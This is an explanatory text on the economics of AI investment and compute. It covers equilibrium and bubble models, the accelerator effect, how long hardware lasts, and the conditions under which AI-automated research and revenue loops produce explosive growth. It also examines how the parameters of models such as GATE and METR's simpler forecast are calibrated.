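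Hardware that wears out quickly weakens this mechanism. Capital that earns a fixed return but shrinks at rate δ is worth that return divided by R + δ, where R is the interest rate. When the interest rate falls from 5 to 2 percent, a power plant that loses 5 percent of its capacity a year gains 43 percent in value, while a chip that loses 25 percent a year gains 11 percent. Caballero finds that faster obsolescence, government deficits or higher borrowing costs for AI firms can each eliminate the high-capital equilibrium. But if AI is productive enough, the low-capital equilibrium disappears, and a collapse of confidence can no longer return the economy to it.

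Caballero calls the paper "a possibility argument" and does not estimate whether the actual economy has two equilibria. In the model, high share prices can encourage investment that justifies them, so they are not proof of a bubble. A loss of confidence can also cause a crash, so a crash would not prove that the investment had been a mistake.

Interest rates may eventually help to distinguish the two models. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the risk-free rate rises by about half a percentage point in the long run, because people who expect to be richer save less, while Caballero expects it to fall. Rates in Caballero's model also stay high early in the boom, so high rates in 2026 are consistent with both models.

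### What a shortfall does to compute

A revenue shortfall can at first increase the compute available for research. In Amodei's illustration, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. If customers paid only $90 billion, serving them would take $30 billion of the compute. The company would lose $10 billion but have $70 billion of compute left for research instead of $50 billion. If somebody covered the loss, the company might train a better model.

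When revenue falls short of forecast, new orders fall much more sharply. After one year, the company in the opening example has revenue of $20 billion instead of $30 billion and lowers its forecast to twofold growth. It now expects to need $48 billion of compute two years later but has already committed to $54 billion, so it orders nothing, even though its revenue is still doubling every year. Economists call this the accelerator effect: investment depends on how fast sales grow, so it can fall even while sales are rising.

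Investment can also fall when nobody has made a mistake. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, the first boom is real and the spending up to 2027 is justified. Yearly investment still drops from $1,090 billion in 2027 to $441 billion after 2030, because firms that have finished expanding only need to replace old equipment.

The stock equation gives the effect on compute. On the trends described earlier, with capital expenditure growing 70 percent a year and computing power per dollar 30 percent, the hardware stock grows about 2.2-fold a year. If 30 percent of it drops out annually, its growth after a change in spending is:

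| Capital expenditure | Growth in the first year | Growth in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 70% a year | 2.2× | 2.2× |
| Stays constant | 1.6× | 1.4× |
| Falls 60%, then stays constant | 1.06× | 1.14× |

If spending stays constant after the change, growth approaches 30 percent a year in both cases, because better chips keep adding computing power. Since companies order so far ahead, the slowdown would begin a year or more after the disappointing sales. It could then hurt revenue, because with less compute, companies would improve the models they sell more slowly.

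A lab's revenue shortfall would also hurt the companies that build for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic's $482 million of capital expenditure in the first half of 2026 with the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not yet started. The leases cover assets on other companies' balance sheets, and those companies borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, while the chip leases run for five. If Anthropic did not renew the chip leases, those power contracts would still have 15 years left. Broadcom and Google would also bear some of the losses through the guarantees that Epoch AI describes.

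### Hardware that outlasts its first owners

A common reply is that the hardware will be useful even if the companies that bought it fail. Goswami compares AI with the roughly 80 million miles of fiber-optic cable that American telecom companies laid in the 1990s. At the peak, 85 to 95 percent of it was unused. WorldCom, Global Crossing and others went bankrupt, but the cable remained. By 2003 it had made bandwidth so cheap that new kinds of internet business became possible.

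Wachter and Wachter prefer the example of American railroads. The network kept growing until 1916, long after the construction boom. Companies later abandoned about 63 percent of the track, but by then the railroads had contributed to decades of economic growth.

Chips become unusable sooner than cable or track, so demand has less time to catch up. The spare fiber took about a decade to fill. If 30 percent of chips stop working each year, only 3 percent would be left after that long. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they account for less of the spending. About 70 percent of the nearly $50 billion in debt financing for Anthropic was for chips.

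In the short run, however, the reply is correct. A data center costs far more to build than to run, so a new owner can profit at prices that would have ruined the old one. A bankruptcy would therefore transfer the chips to new owners but leave most of them running, and lower rental prices would help any lab that still had money. There is also little sign so far of idle capacity like the unused fiber. Goswami reports that the newest chips are in short supply, although many companies outside the AI industry use less than half the capacity of the chips they own.

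## When does the loop speed itself up?

An AI company's compute can grow quickly for years without its growth speeding up. Whether growth speeds up depends mainly on how strongly revenue responds to compute and on how much research AI can do.

### A small model

The following model is an illustration made for this text, not a published one. Revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to a power e, so 1 percent more effective compute brings e percent more revenue. Investment in chips is a fixed multiple, m, of revenue:

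revenue = b × (Q × S)^e

investment = m × revenue

As before, Q is the hardware stock, S is software efficiency, H is hardware efficiency and δ is the share of the stock that drops out each year. The constant b only sets the units. Putting investment into the stock equation and dividing by Q gives:

growth rate of Q = m × b × (Q × S)^e × H / Q − δ

Growth stays constant only if new chips remain a constant share of the stock. The amount of new computing power grows at a rate of e × (g_Q + g_S) + g_H, where g is the continuous growth rate of each quantity, and the stock grows at g_Q. Setting the two rates equal and solving for g_Q gives:

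g_Q = (g_H + e × g_S) / (1 − e)

As long as e is below 1, growth moves toward this rate from any starting point. If the stock grows faster than this, it also grows faster than revenue, so new chips become a smaller share of the stock and its growth slows; if it grows more slowly, that share rises and growth speeds up.

Suppose that each year hardware efficiency grows 1.4 times, the traditional pace of Moore's law, and software efficiency triples. The continuous rates are 0.34 and 1.10. With e at 0.3, g_Q is (0.34 + 0.33) / 0.7, or 0.95, so the stock grows about 2.6 times a year.

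| e | Yearly growth of the stock | Yearly growth of revenue | Growth of the stock if software stopped improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4× | none | 1.4× |
| 0.3 | 2.6× | 1.9× | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 5.9× | 4.2× | 2.0× |
| 0.7 | 40× | 28× | 3.1× |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

The multiple m does not appear in the growth formula. If investors become more generous and m doubles, growth jumps and then falls back to its old rate. The stock ends up permanently larger than it would have been, by a factor of 2.7 when e is 0.3 and 4 when e is 0.5. A burst of fundraising can therefore look like acceleration for a few years even when the loop is no stronger.

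Growth of 5.9 times a year is very fast, but it is not self-sustaining acceleration. At any e below 1, the stock would stop growing if hardware and software efficiency stopped improving, because the loop only multiplies growth that comes from outside it, by 1 / (1 − e). At e = 1, with efficiency improving as assumed, new chips as a share of the stock would rise 4.2-fold every year. If e is above 1, the stock would become infinite on a particular date, so the model must fail before then.

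The formula suits a single company better than the whole industry, because when every buyer expands at once, chip prices rise and H grows more slowly. The formula also takes software progress as given, although AI companies increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments.

### Letting AI do the research

Davidson and colleagues represent the links between fields of research as a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one stock accumulates faster when another is 1 percent larger. Growth becomes explosive when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

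A simpler sum is enough when all the links run through one pool of AI labor:

a_chips / β_chips + a_software / β_software + economic feedback > 1

Here *a* is the share of a field's tasks that AI does, and *β* is the measure of diminishing returns given earlier. A 1 percent rise in the supply of AI labor raises research effort in a field by *a* percent and eventually raises the field's efficiency by *a* / *β* percent. Better chips and better software both increase the amount of AI labor that a given sum can buy. The economic term covers the extra output that AI produces, which pays for more compute. The left side is therefore the further percentage increase in AI labor that a 1 percent increase eventually causes.

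Davidson and colleagues calculate how much automation explosive growth would require:

| Where AI does tasks | Share of tasks needed | How the sum reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research only | 20% | 0.20 × 5 |
| Chip and software research | 17% | 0.17 × (5 + 1) |
| Everywhere, including production | 13% | 0.13 × (5 + 1 + about 1.5) |

The 5 is 1 / β for chips and the 1 is 1 / β for software. The 1.5 is an approximation for the rest of the economy. It consists of 1 for the output that AI adds directly and about 0.5 for better technology outside computing, assuming that ordinary capital earns a third of income.

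These thresholds are low mainly because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. If chip research became as difficult as software research, with a β of 1, the threshold for the two fields together would rise from 17 to 50 percent, and the threshold for automation everywhere would be about 29 percent. This is plausible, since chips are approaching physical limits.

In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5 percent of tasks in every other sector, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the sum above, full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 when β is 1, which alone would put the total on the borderline. The 5 percent automation elsewhere adds about 0.3 and takes the total past it.

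The result therefore depends on the returns to software research, which are uncertain. If they were 0.7 instead of 1, the total would be about 1.0, and growth might not explode. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines improve. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that such a machine would unquestionably lead to one.

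### Combining research with revenue

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for a company or an economy in which AI does research and also earns the money to buy compute. With simpler symbols than theirs, it is:

r × s / β + y × (t + d) + s × y × (x + k) / β > 1

| Symbol | A 1 percent rise in this | Raises this by the symbol's value, in percent |
|---|---|---|
| r | Model capability | Yearly algorithmic progress |
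| s | Software efficiency | Model capability |
| y | Model capability | Revenue, or GDP |
| t | Training compute | Model capability |
| d | Data | Model capability |
| x | Experimental compute | Yearly algorithmic progress |
| k | Inference compute used for research | Yearly algorithmic progress |

The first term represents the core loop, in which better models find better algorithms, which improve the models further without new chips. The second represents the loop in which better models earn money that pays for training compute and data. The third represents spending on research compute. The condition assumes that spending on each input rises one for one with revenue, and that neither algorithmic progress nor the training-and-data loop can sustain an acceleration on its own.

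The small model is the special case in which neither AI nor extra research compute speeds up algorithmic progress, and data does not matter. That leaves only y × t, which equals e.

Adding research compute lowers the bar considerably. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally, returns to research are 1, and compute has a weight of two thirds in research. The condition then simplifies to:

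core loop + e + ⅔ × e > 1

Without the core loop, growth would keep speeding up once e passed 0.6. In the small model, e had to reach 1, because revenue paid for more chips but didn't improve software.

The value of e is far larger when y refers to a leading AI company's revenue than when it refers to GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, who on average expect AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises 15 points a year, this forecast corresponds to an e of about 0.001 for the economy as a whole.

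### A 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate only the core loop. They measure progress in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data from Epoch AI suggest that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, so algorithms must become about 15 percent more efficient to add one point. If returns to research are 1, research effort must then rise by 15 percent to keep progress at the same pace. If a model that is one point better makes research at least 15 percent more productive, each point of progress offsets the added difficulty of the next.

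For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

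The true figure for that period was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain. Engineers' work is also only one input to research. If labor has a weight of one third, quadrupling its productivity raises research effort by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

The gain per point may also have been rising, which the average would not show. If the gain started at zero and rose steadily, an average of 9 percent would mean the latest points were worth about 17 percent each, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the gain has been increasing and do not rule out an acceleration in the near future.

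The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho believes, returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. If returns are only 0.7, the threshold is 22 percent. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that AI research has not started to accelerate by itself, and it provides very little information about how far away that point is.

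It also leaves out the two revenue terms, both of which are positive. At 9 percent a point, the core loop's strength is about 0.56, so e would have to be 0.26 to bring the total to 1, compared with 0.49 at 3 percent a point. Many combinations that fail the test for software alone would pass if the company spent its growing revenue on compute.

### Accelerations that fade

Passing the threshold once does not guarantee lasting acceleration. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one. Even if they reduced that part's compute needs to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. They give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If it already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can improve it by at most a factor of two.

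AI may also get better at research without getting better at most paid work. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm runs faster, but most paid work has no such test. Algorithmic progress could then accelerate while revenue grew at its old pace, leaving AI companies no extra money for chips. If that progress depended on larger training runs, as the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest, the acceleration would eventually stall.

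### The tasks that AI cannot do

The strongest objection to explosive growth in the whole economy is that the tasks still done by people may limit total output. Davidson and colleagues' thresholds assume that unlimited AI labor on some tasks can make up for scarce human labor on others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that it cannot. They call the scarce tasks weak links, because total output would stay finite even if the output of every other task were infinite.

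They calculate what would happen if AI did a group of tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same:

output afterwards / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is these tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. Mental work that a person could do remotely is about a third of GDP, if it earns half of all labor income.

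| σ | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from infinitely productive mental work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, and the history of computing gives their view some support. Computing power has become roughly 100 million times more abundant since the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had for the previous century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) makes the same point. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) reports that computing's share of US output has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since the 1980s, because falling prices canceled out much of the growth in use.

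Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation. The strength of this loop, Φ, has the same role as e in the small model. When Φ is below 1, income per person eventually grows at:

growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. They simulate two cases. In the first, machines improve on each task 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American business since 1950. Φ is 0.95, and with population growth of 1 percent the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. But the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. Growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had never changed.

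In the second case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Φ rises to 2.06, and growth accelerates, passing 6 percent by 2030 and approaching 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but if people must always do some essential tasks, income never becomes infinite. In newer simulations in Jones's slides, growth accelerates somewhat faster, rising from 4.7 to 7.3 and then 13 percent.

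Both cases rest on fragile historical measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The first case is also borderline, since Φ would be slightly above 1 if owners of capital eventually received 38 percent of income instead of 36.

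Weak links constrain an AI company's revenue much less. Even the 19 percent gain would be worth about $6 trillion a year in the United States, more than 40 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. If AI companies captured a tenth of that gain, their revenue could more than quadruple.

### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Davidson and colleagues accept in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* (World Commerce Review) that bottlenecks matter. As AI workers become abundant on the tasks they can do, each additional worker adds less, and growth caused by AI trails off. But AI can also take over new tasks, where extra workers are valuable again. If it does so fast enough, they argue, growth still becomes explosive.

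Jones and Tonetti's own equations show how fast that would have to be. When capital's share of income is stable, and other influences on productivity have faded, growth in income per person is:

growth = growth in people's own productivity + x / (1 − σ)

Here x is the rate at which the set of tasks that still need people shrinks. With σ at 0.3 and people improving by 0.5 percent a year, each percentage point of x adds 1.43 percentage points to growth. If x matched the historical rate for private business, 1.7 percent a year, growth would be about 3 percent. At the computer industry's rate of 4 percent, it would be about 6 percent. If AI took over a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, growth would be about 29 percent.

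So the two groups disagree more about the future value of x than about economics. Jones and Tonetti estimate x from decades in which each new kind of task needed a new kind of machine. That history is a poor guide to how quickly a general AI system could spread, since it could take over many tasks at once. It is a fairly good guide to how long it would take to build robots for the physical tasks and for businesses and regulators to allow the change.

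Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, further objects that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back. The model also lacks a separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow with investment and replace slowly growing human labor. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them. Davidson and colleagues' model does have a separate AI research loop, which is one reason its explosion comes decades sooner.

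### Months for software, years for chips

A condition such as Φ > 1 determines whether growth speeds up, but not how soon anyone would notice. In a simplified version of their model with a single equation, Jones and Tonetti calculate the time until growth becomes infinite:

years = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × starting growth rate)

In the computer-industry case, growth starts at 4.2 percent a year and the formula gives 23 years. The full simulation gives about 40 years, because the remaining human tasks slow the loop down. Software efficiency grows much faster than an economy. If it triples every year, its continuous growth rate is about 110 percent a year, and a loop with the same Φ would take less than a year.

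Software loops are also quicker because a better algorithm can run on chips that a company already has. Economic loops take longer because customers have to adopt a new model, lenders have to agree to finance more compute, and builders have to finish data centers. Local opposition can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled because of it in the first three months of 2026. Their calibration leaves out the economic loops because of these delays.

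That is reasonable for a one-year forecast but less so for a five-year one, because a company could complete the economic loop two or three times in five years. If a shortage of experimental compute slowed software research, revenue from better models could pay for the chips needed to speed it up again.

In the small model, revenue turns into working chips immediately. Adding a fixed delay of two years would not change the steady growth rate when e is below 1. Investment would depend on revenue from two years earlier, which would be smaller than current revenue by a constant proportion. When e is above 1, growth would still speed up, but the delay would prevent the stock from becoming infinite on a particular date, because purchases in the next two years would depend on revenue that companies had already earned.

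*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that, for feedback loops in general, growth can become infinite by a particular date only if the time needed to go round the loop falls rapidly toward zero. Many economic models ignore this time, which makes such an explosion look too easy. Growth can also follow a range of paths between exponential growth and a true explosion, where the growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite. The small model at e = 1 follows one of these paths.

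Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Capability would become infinite after two years. If no doubling could take less than three months, perhaps because experiments take that long, growth would speed up for 18 months and then hold steady at 16-fold a year.

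## How are the parameters estimated, and which can the data pin down?

Whether and when a model's loop speeds up depends on numbers such as the elasticity of revenue and the returns to research. Economists calibrate a model by choosing these numbers so that its output matches known facts. Some of the numbers come from official statistics and are accurate to within a few percent, while others are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of 10,000.

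### Five ways to set a parameter

The simplest method is direct measurement. *GATE* needs a figure for world output at the start of its simulations. The World Bank put it at about $106 trillion in 2023, and adding a year of 3 percent growth gives roughly $110 trillion. Users can choose a value within a narrow range, from $105 trillion to $115 trillion.

Modelers can also estimate a parameter by fitting a trend. Cunningham and colleagues plot models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index against the logarithm of their training compute. The slope is the 15 points per tenfold increase in compute used earlier. They assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as extra compute does. Data on training compute are scarce for models released since 2024, so the slope mostly reflects older ones.

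Where AI data do not exist, modelers borrow values from elsewhere. *GATE* draws on a chess program for its research equations and on studies of the whole economy for ρ, which sets how well plentiful work on some tasks makes up for scarce work on others. Those studies put the elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. This gives a ρ of about −0.65, but users can choose any value from −5 to −0.2. If AI could do unlimited work on half of all tasks and nobody changed jobs, total work could rise at most 1.15-fold with a ρ of −5, 2.9-fold with −0.65 and 32-fold with −0.2.

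A fourth method is to solve for the parameter value that makes the model reproduce today's economy. *GATE* sets its starting share of automated tasks this way.

The last method is expert judgment with random sampling. The forecaster picks a plausible range for each parameter, draws values at random and runs the model many times. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, uses triangular distributions, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to a peak, then falls in a straight line to zero at the highest. The spread of results reflects the forecaster's uncertainty only about the parameters that vary.

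### Solving for the share of tasks already automated

*GATE* estimates that AI could already do about 10 percent of tasks at the start of 2025. Nobody has counted these tasks, so *GATE* holds its other parameters at their defaults and finds the share of automated tasks at which the model's economy would spend as much on compute as the real one does.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose AI supplies x times as much work on each automated task as people supply on each remaining task, and AI does a share f of all tasks. Then:

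compute's share of payments for work = f × x^ρ / (f × x^ρ + 1 − f)

If x is 1,000 and ρ is −0.65, compute receives 0.06 percent of all payments when f, the share of tasks AI does, is 5 percent, 0.12 percent when f is 10 percent, and 0.28 percent when f is 20 percent. The payments are small because AI's work is so plentiful that each unit is worth little. A modeler who observes 0.12 percent would conclude that f is 10 percent.

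The answer depends on the other parameters being right. If ρ were −0.5, the same 0.12 percent would imply that AI does 4 percent of tasks, and if ρ were −0.8, it would imply 24 percent. *GATE*'s range for f is narrower, at 5 to 20 percent, although its range for ρ is much wider than −0.8 to −0.5.

The estimate also depends on which spending the modeler matches. The main text of *GATE* refers to current spending, but an appendix uses the share of world output that went to compute by the 2000s, about 0.1 percent. As a check, the appendix cites a study of how much automation changed the content of work between 1987 and 2017, which also gives about 10 percent, but for machines of every kind. Companies now buy chips for work they expect AI to do later, so matching 2026 spending would count that work as already automated.

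### The compute needed for full automation

There are no comparable data for estimating the two parameters that link compute to automation. One is F, the effective compute at which AI can do every task. Epoch AI's default is 10^36.5 FLOP, a rough central estimate from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which compared AI training with the computation performed by the human brain and by evolution. The range, also from Cotra, is 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a factor of 100 million. If the largest training run grew tenfold a year from its starting size of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach the low end in about 7 years, the default in 11 and the high end in 15.

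The other parameter is the FLOP gap between the start of automation and F. Epoch AI expresses it as a fraction of the distance from the largest existing training run to F, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default fraction is 55 percent, so the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude and automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP.

The 55 percent comes from studies that expect AI to automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. On the trend Epoch AI used, training compute grows 100,000-fold in that time, reaching roughly the point where automation starts to rise. The low end of the range, 40 percent, comes from assuming that a 100-fold increase in compute could take AI from insignificance to automating half the economy. The high end, 80 percent, comes from assuming that AI needs only 100 times more compute than today's largest training run before automation starts to rise.

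This argument seems to mix physical and effective compute. The fraction refers to effective compute, which also grows through better software, but five powers of ten in a decade is only 3.2-fold a year. That is slower than the growth Cunningham and colleagues cite for physical training compute alone, which is 4 to 5 times a year since 2010. If the five powers of ten are physical compute, and software efficiency also doubled every 16 months, as Epoch AI assumes for early 2025, effective compute would grow by about 7.3 powers of ten in a decade. The fraction would then be about 32 percent, which is below the range.

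Better data would not determine either parameter soon. No AI system can do every task, so F has not been observed, and researchers can measure the gap only after automation has started to rise.

| *GATE* parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | Official statistics |
| Compute for running AI, per year | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁷–10²⁹ | Chip estimates, cut tenfold by judgment |
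| Substitution between tasks (ρ) | −0.65 | −5 to −0.2 | Studies of the whole economy |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5–20% | Solved from spending on compute |
| Compute to match a worker for a year, easiest task | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10¹³–10¹⁷ | Early software for reading printed characters |
| Compute to match a worker for a year, hardest task | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²²–10²⁶ | Estimate for the human brain, adjusted upward |
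| Effective compute for full automation (F) | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10³³–10⁴¹ | Comparisons with biology |
| FLOP gap, as a fraction of the distance to F | 55% | 40–80% | Judgment |

Even the default value of φ differs between Epoch AI's documentation and the paper on *GATE*. The documentation lists returns to software research of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14, which together imply a φ of 0.11. The paper calculates φ before converting λ from labor to dollars, which gives a φ of 0.32 and returns per dollar of only 0.44. To keep software improving at its initial rate, research spending would have to grow 75 percent a year with the documentation's values and fivefold a year with the paper's. According to Epoch AI, growth accelerates when returns are above 1 and slows when they are below 1, so the documentation's values imply accelerating growth and the paper's imply slowing growth.

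### Everything grew at once

Revenue, hardware and software efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially over the same few years. On a logarithmic scale each is close to a straight line, and statistical methods can't separate the effects of several straight lines that rise together, a problem economists call collinearity.

In the small model described earlier, revenue is proportional to effective compute raised to the power e. Writing this in growth rates and solving for e gives:

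e = ln(revenue growth) / [ln(hardware growth) + ln(software growth)]

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 4.7 times in 2025, and the world's hardware stock has been growing about 3.3 times a year. Taking natural logs of the growth factors, the elasticity e is 1.55 / (1.19 + 1.10), or 0.68, if software efficiency triples every year, and 1.55 / (1.19 + 2.30), or 0.44, if it grows tenfold. Estimates of software progress differ by at least that much, so revenue data alone can't determine the elasticity.

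Both figures also assume that effective compute explains all of the revenue growth, but some of that growth came from customers starting to use what AI could already do. The table gives e for different amounts of growth from this wider adoption.

| Revenue growth from adoption alone | e if software triples yearly | e if software grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1.5× a year | 0.50 | 0.33 |
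| 2× a year | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 3× a year | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Every entry fits the growth figures exactly, but the entries imply very different long-run growth rates. If hardware efficiency grows 1.4 times a year, the small model's hardware stock eventually grows about 28-fold a year with the top left entry and 11-fold with the top right. If adoption doubled revenue each year and then stopped raising it, the stock would eventually grow 3.3-fold a year.

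The estimate of e also depends on the choice of hardware data. OpenAI and Anthropic increased their own compute about 4.9-fold in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, because they gained a larger share of the world's chips. Using 4.9 instead of 3.3, and assuming no growth from adoption, lowers e to 0.58 or 0.40.

Another year of growth at the same rates would not help separate the effects. That requires one quantity to leave its trend while the others stay on theirs, as in the earlier example of a construction delay at one company.

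The research parameters have the same problem. As long as effort and efficiency both grow steadily, the data determine only the ratio λ / φ. If both triple every year, for example, λ and φ could both be 0.4 or both be 0.1. But if AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 100, progress would become 6.3 times faster in the first case and only 1.6 times faster in the second. This speedup depends on λ itself, so *GATE* needs the chess data to set λ.

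Researchers infer software efficiency from the improvement that training compute doesn't explain, so it also isn't an independent measurement. If they overestimate the growth of training compute by a factor of 1.5, they underestimate software progress by the same factor. The two errors cancel in effective compute, so researchers know its total growth better than they know how much each part contributed.

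### Which parameters move the results most?

A sensitivity test changes one parameter at a time and records how much the results change. For *GATE*, Epoch AI names the returns to hardware and software research, the FLOP gap fraction and F as the most important parameters. It bases this on the developers' experience with the model; according to the documentation, a full sensitivity analysis is still planned. Two of these parameters are set largely by judgment, and the published values for another conflict.

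In tests with modest returns to research, *GATE* still projected enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute.

Some apparent sensitivity comes from the software that solves the model. It starts with a guess about how the planner divides output and compute over 160 years, then adjusts the guess until the result stops improving. It can stop before it reaches the best plan. Epoch AI advises users who get a surprising result to change the parameters slightly and check whether the result holds. *GATE* also solves a simpler version of the problem and checks that the full solution does at least as well. The FLOP gap, one of the parameters users most need to vary, is also one of the three most likely to cause problems for the solver.

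The AI Futures Model depends heavily on a parameter that determines whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier to achieve than the one before. METR reports that changing this parameter could move the date when AI automates all of a company's coding from 2028 to 2049. The date also depends on how much AI is assumed to speed up research before then. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast this milestone about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because it now expected a smaller speedup.

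### A model with eight parameters

METR's simpler model is a response to this sensitivity. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR's has 8. It leaves out time horizons altogether and forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can automate, f. Its two equations are:

growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(−β)

f = 1 / [1 + (E / (C × S))^v]

S is software efficiency, L is human research labor and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ set how much labor and compute contribute to research, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can automate half of the work, and v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute.

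People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation concentrates their effort. When f, the automated share of tasks, is 50 percent, each remaining task gets twice as much human labor, and when f is 99 percent, it gets 100 times as much. In the model, f never reaches 100 percent. The model also assumes that AI finishes its own tasks so quickly that they never delay the rest.

Most of the inputs are educated guesses. METR puts f between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, β between 0.3 and 1, and labor's share of the combined exponent α + ζ between 12 and 35 percent. Until 2029, human labor doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold each year, and both grow more slowly after that. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in 2032.

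In METR's own test, β and v affect this date most. The range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. At the low end, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes about 1,000 times more effective compute, and at the high end it takes 240 million times more. If effective compute grew 13-fold a year (2.6-fold from compute and fivefold from software efficiency), that would take 2.7 years at the low end and 7.5 at the high end. Labor's share of research matters much less, because automation and new chips both add to research quickly. Raising β to 0.9 moves the median date only to 2034.

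The main benefit of the simpler model is that researchers could measure its important inputs. If speeding up research by a factor of u means that AI has automated a share f = 1 − 1/u of the work, a survey or experiment that measures u also gives f, and repeating it with better models gives v. The estimates don't agree yet. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which corresponds to an f of 29 to 50 percent. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported corresponds to 75 percent.

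Having fewer parameters doesn't make the forecast more certain. Every simulation starts with software improving fivefold a year, although METR lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties. The simulations also use the same path for compute, so they can't show what happens if investment collapses. METR doubts that anyone could test the model against earlier years, because AI automated very little research before 2025. The author spent about 15 hours on the model and does not put much weight on the exact date.

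The model suits questions about research better than questions about investment, because it has no revenue and nothing that happens in it changes how many chips companies buy.

### What companies could publish

AI companies already have much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could measure, and think it would be feasible to share them. They consider three gaps the most serious: how fast algorithms improve inside the companies; how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and inference; and how much AI contributes to research. The table gives the main requests.

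| What companies could publish | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training | How fast software efficiency is growing |
| Efficiency gains measured at several training scales | Whether better algorithms still help when compute stops growing |
| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How fast human research effort is growing |
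| Spending on experimental compute, by field and year | How much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow research |
| Spending on inference for research | How strongly better models speed up research |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | How fast research effort is growing, as a check on the other figures |
| Randomized trials of newer models against older ones | How much research each gain in capability adds |
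| Results of AI systems on real training problems | Whether benchmark scores reflect useful research |
| Spending on data | Whether capability depends on data as well as compute |
| Revenue over time | How much of AI's value its developers capture |
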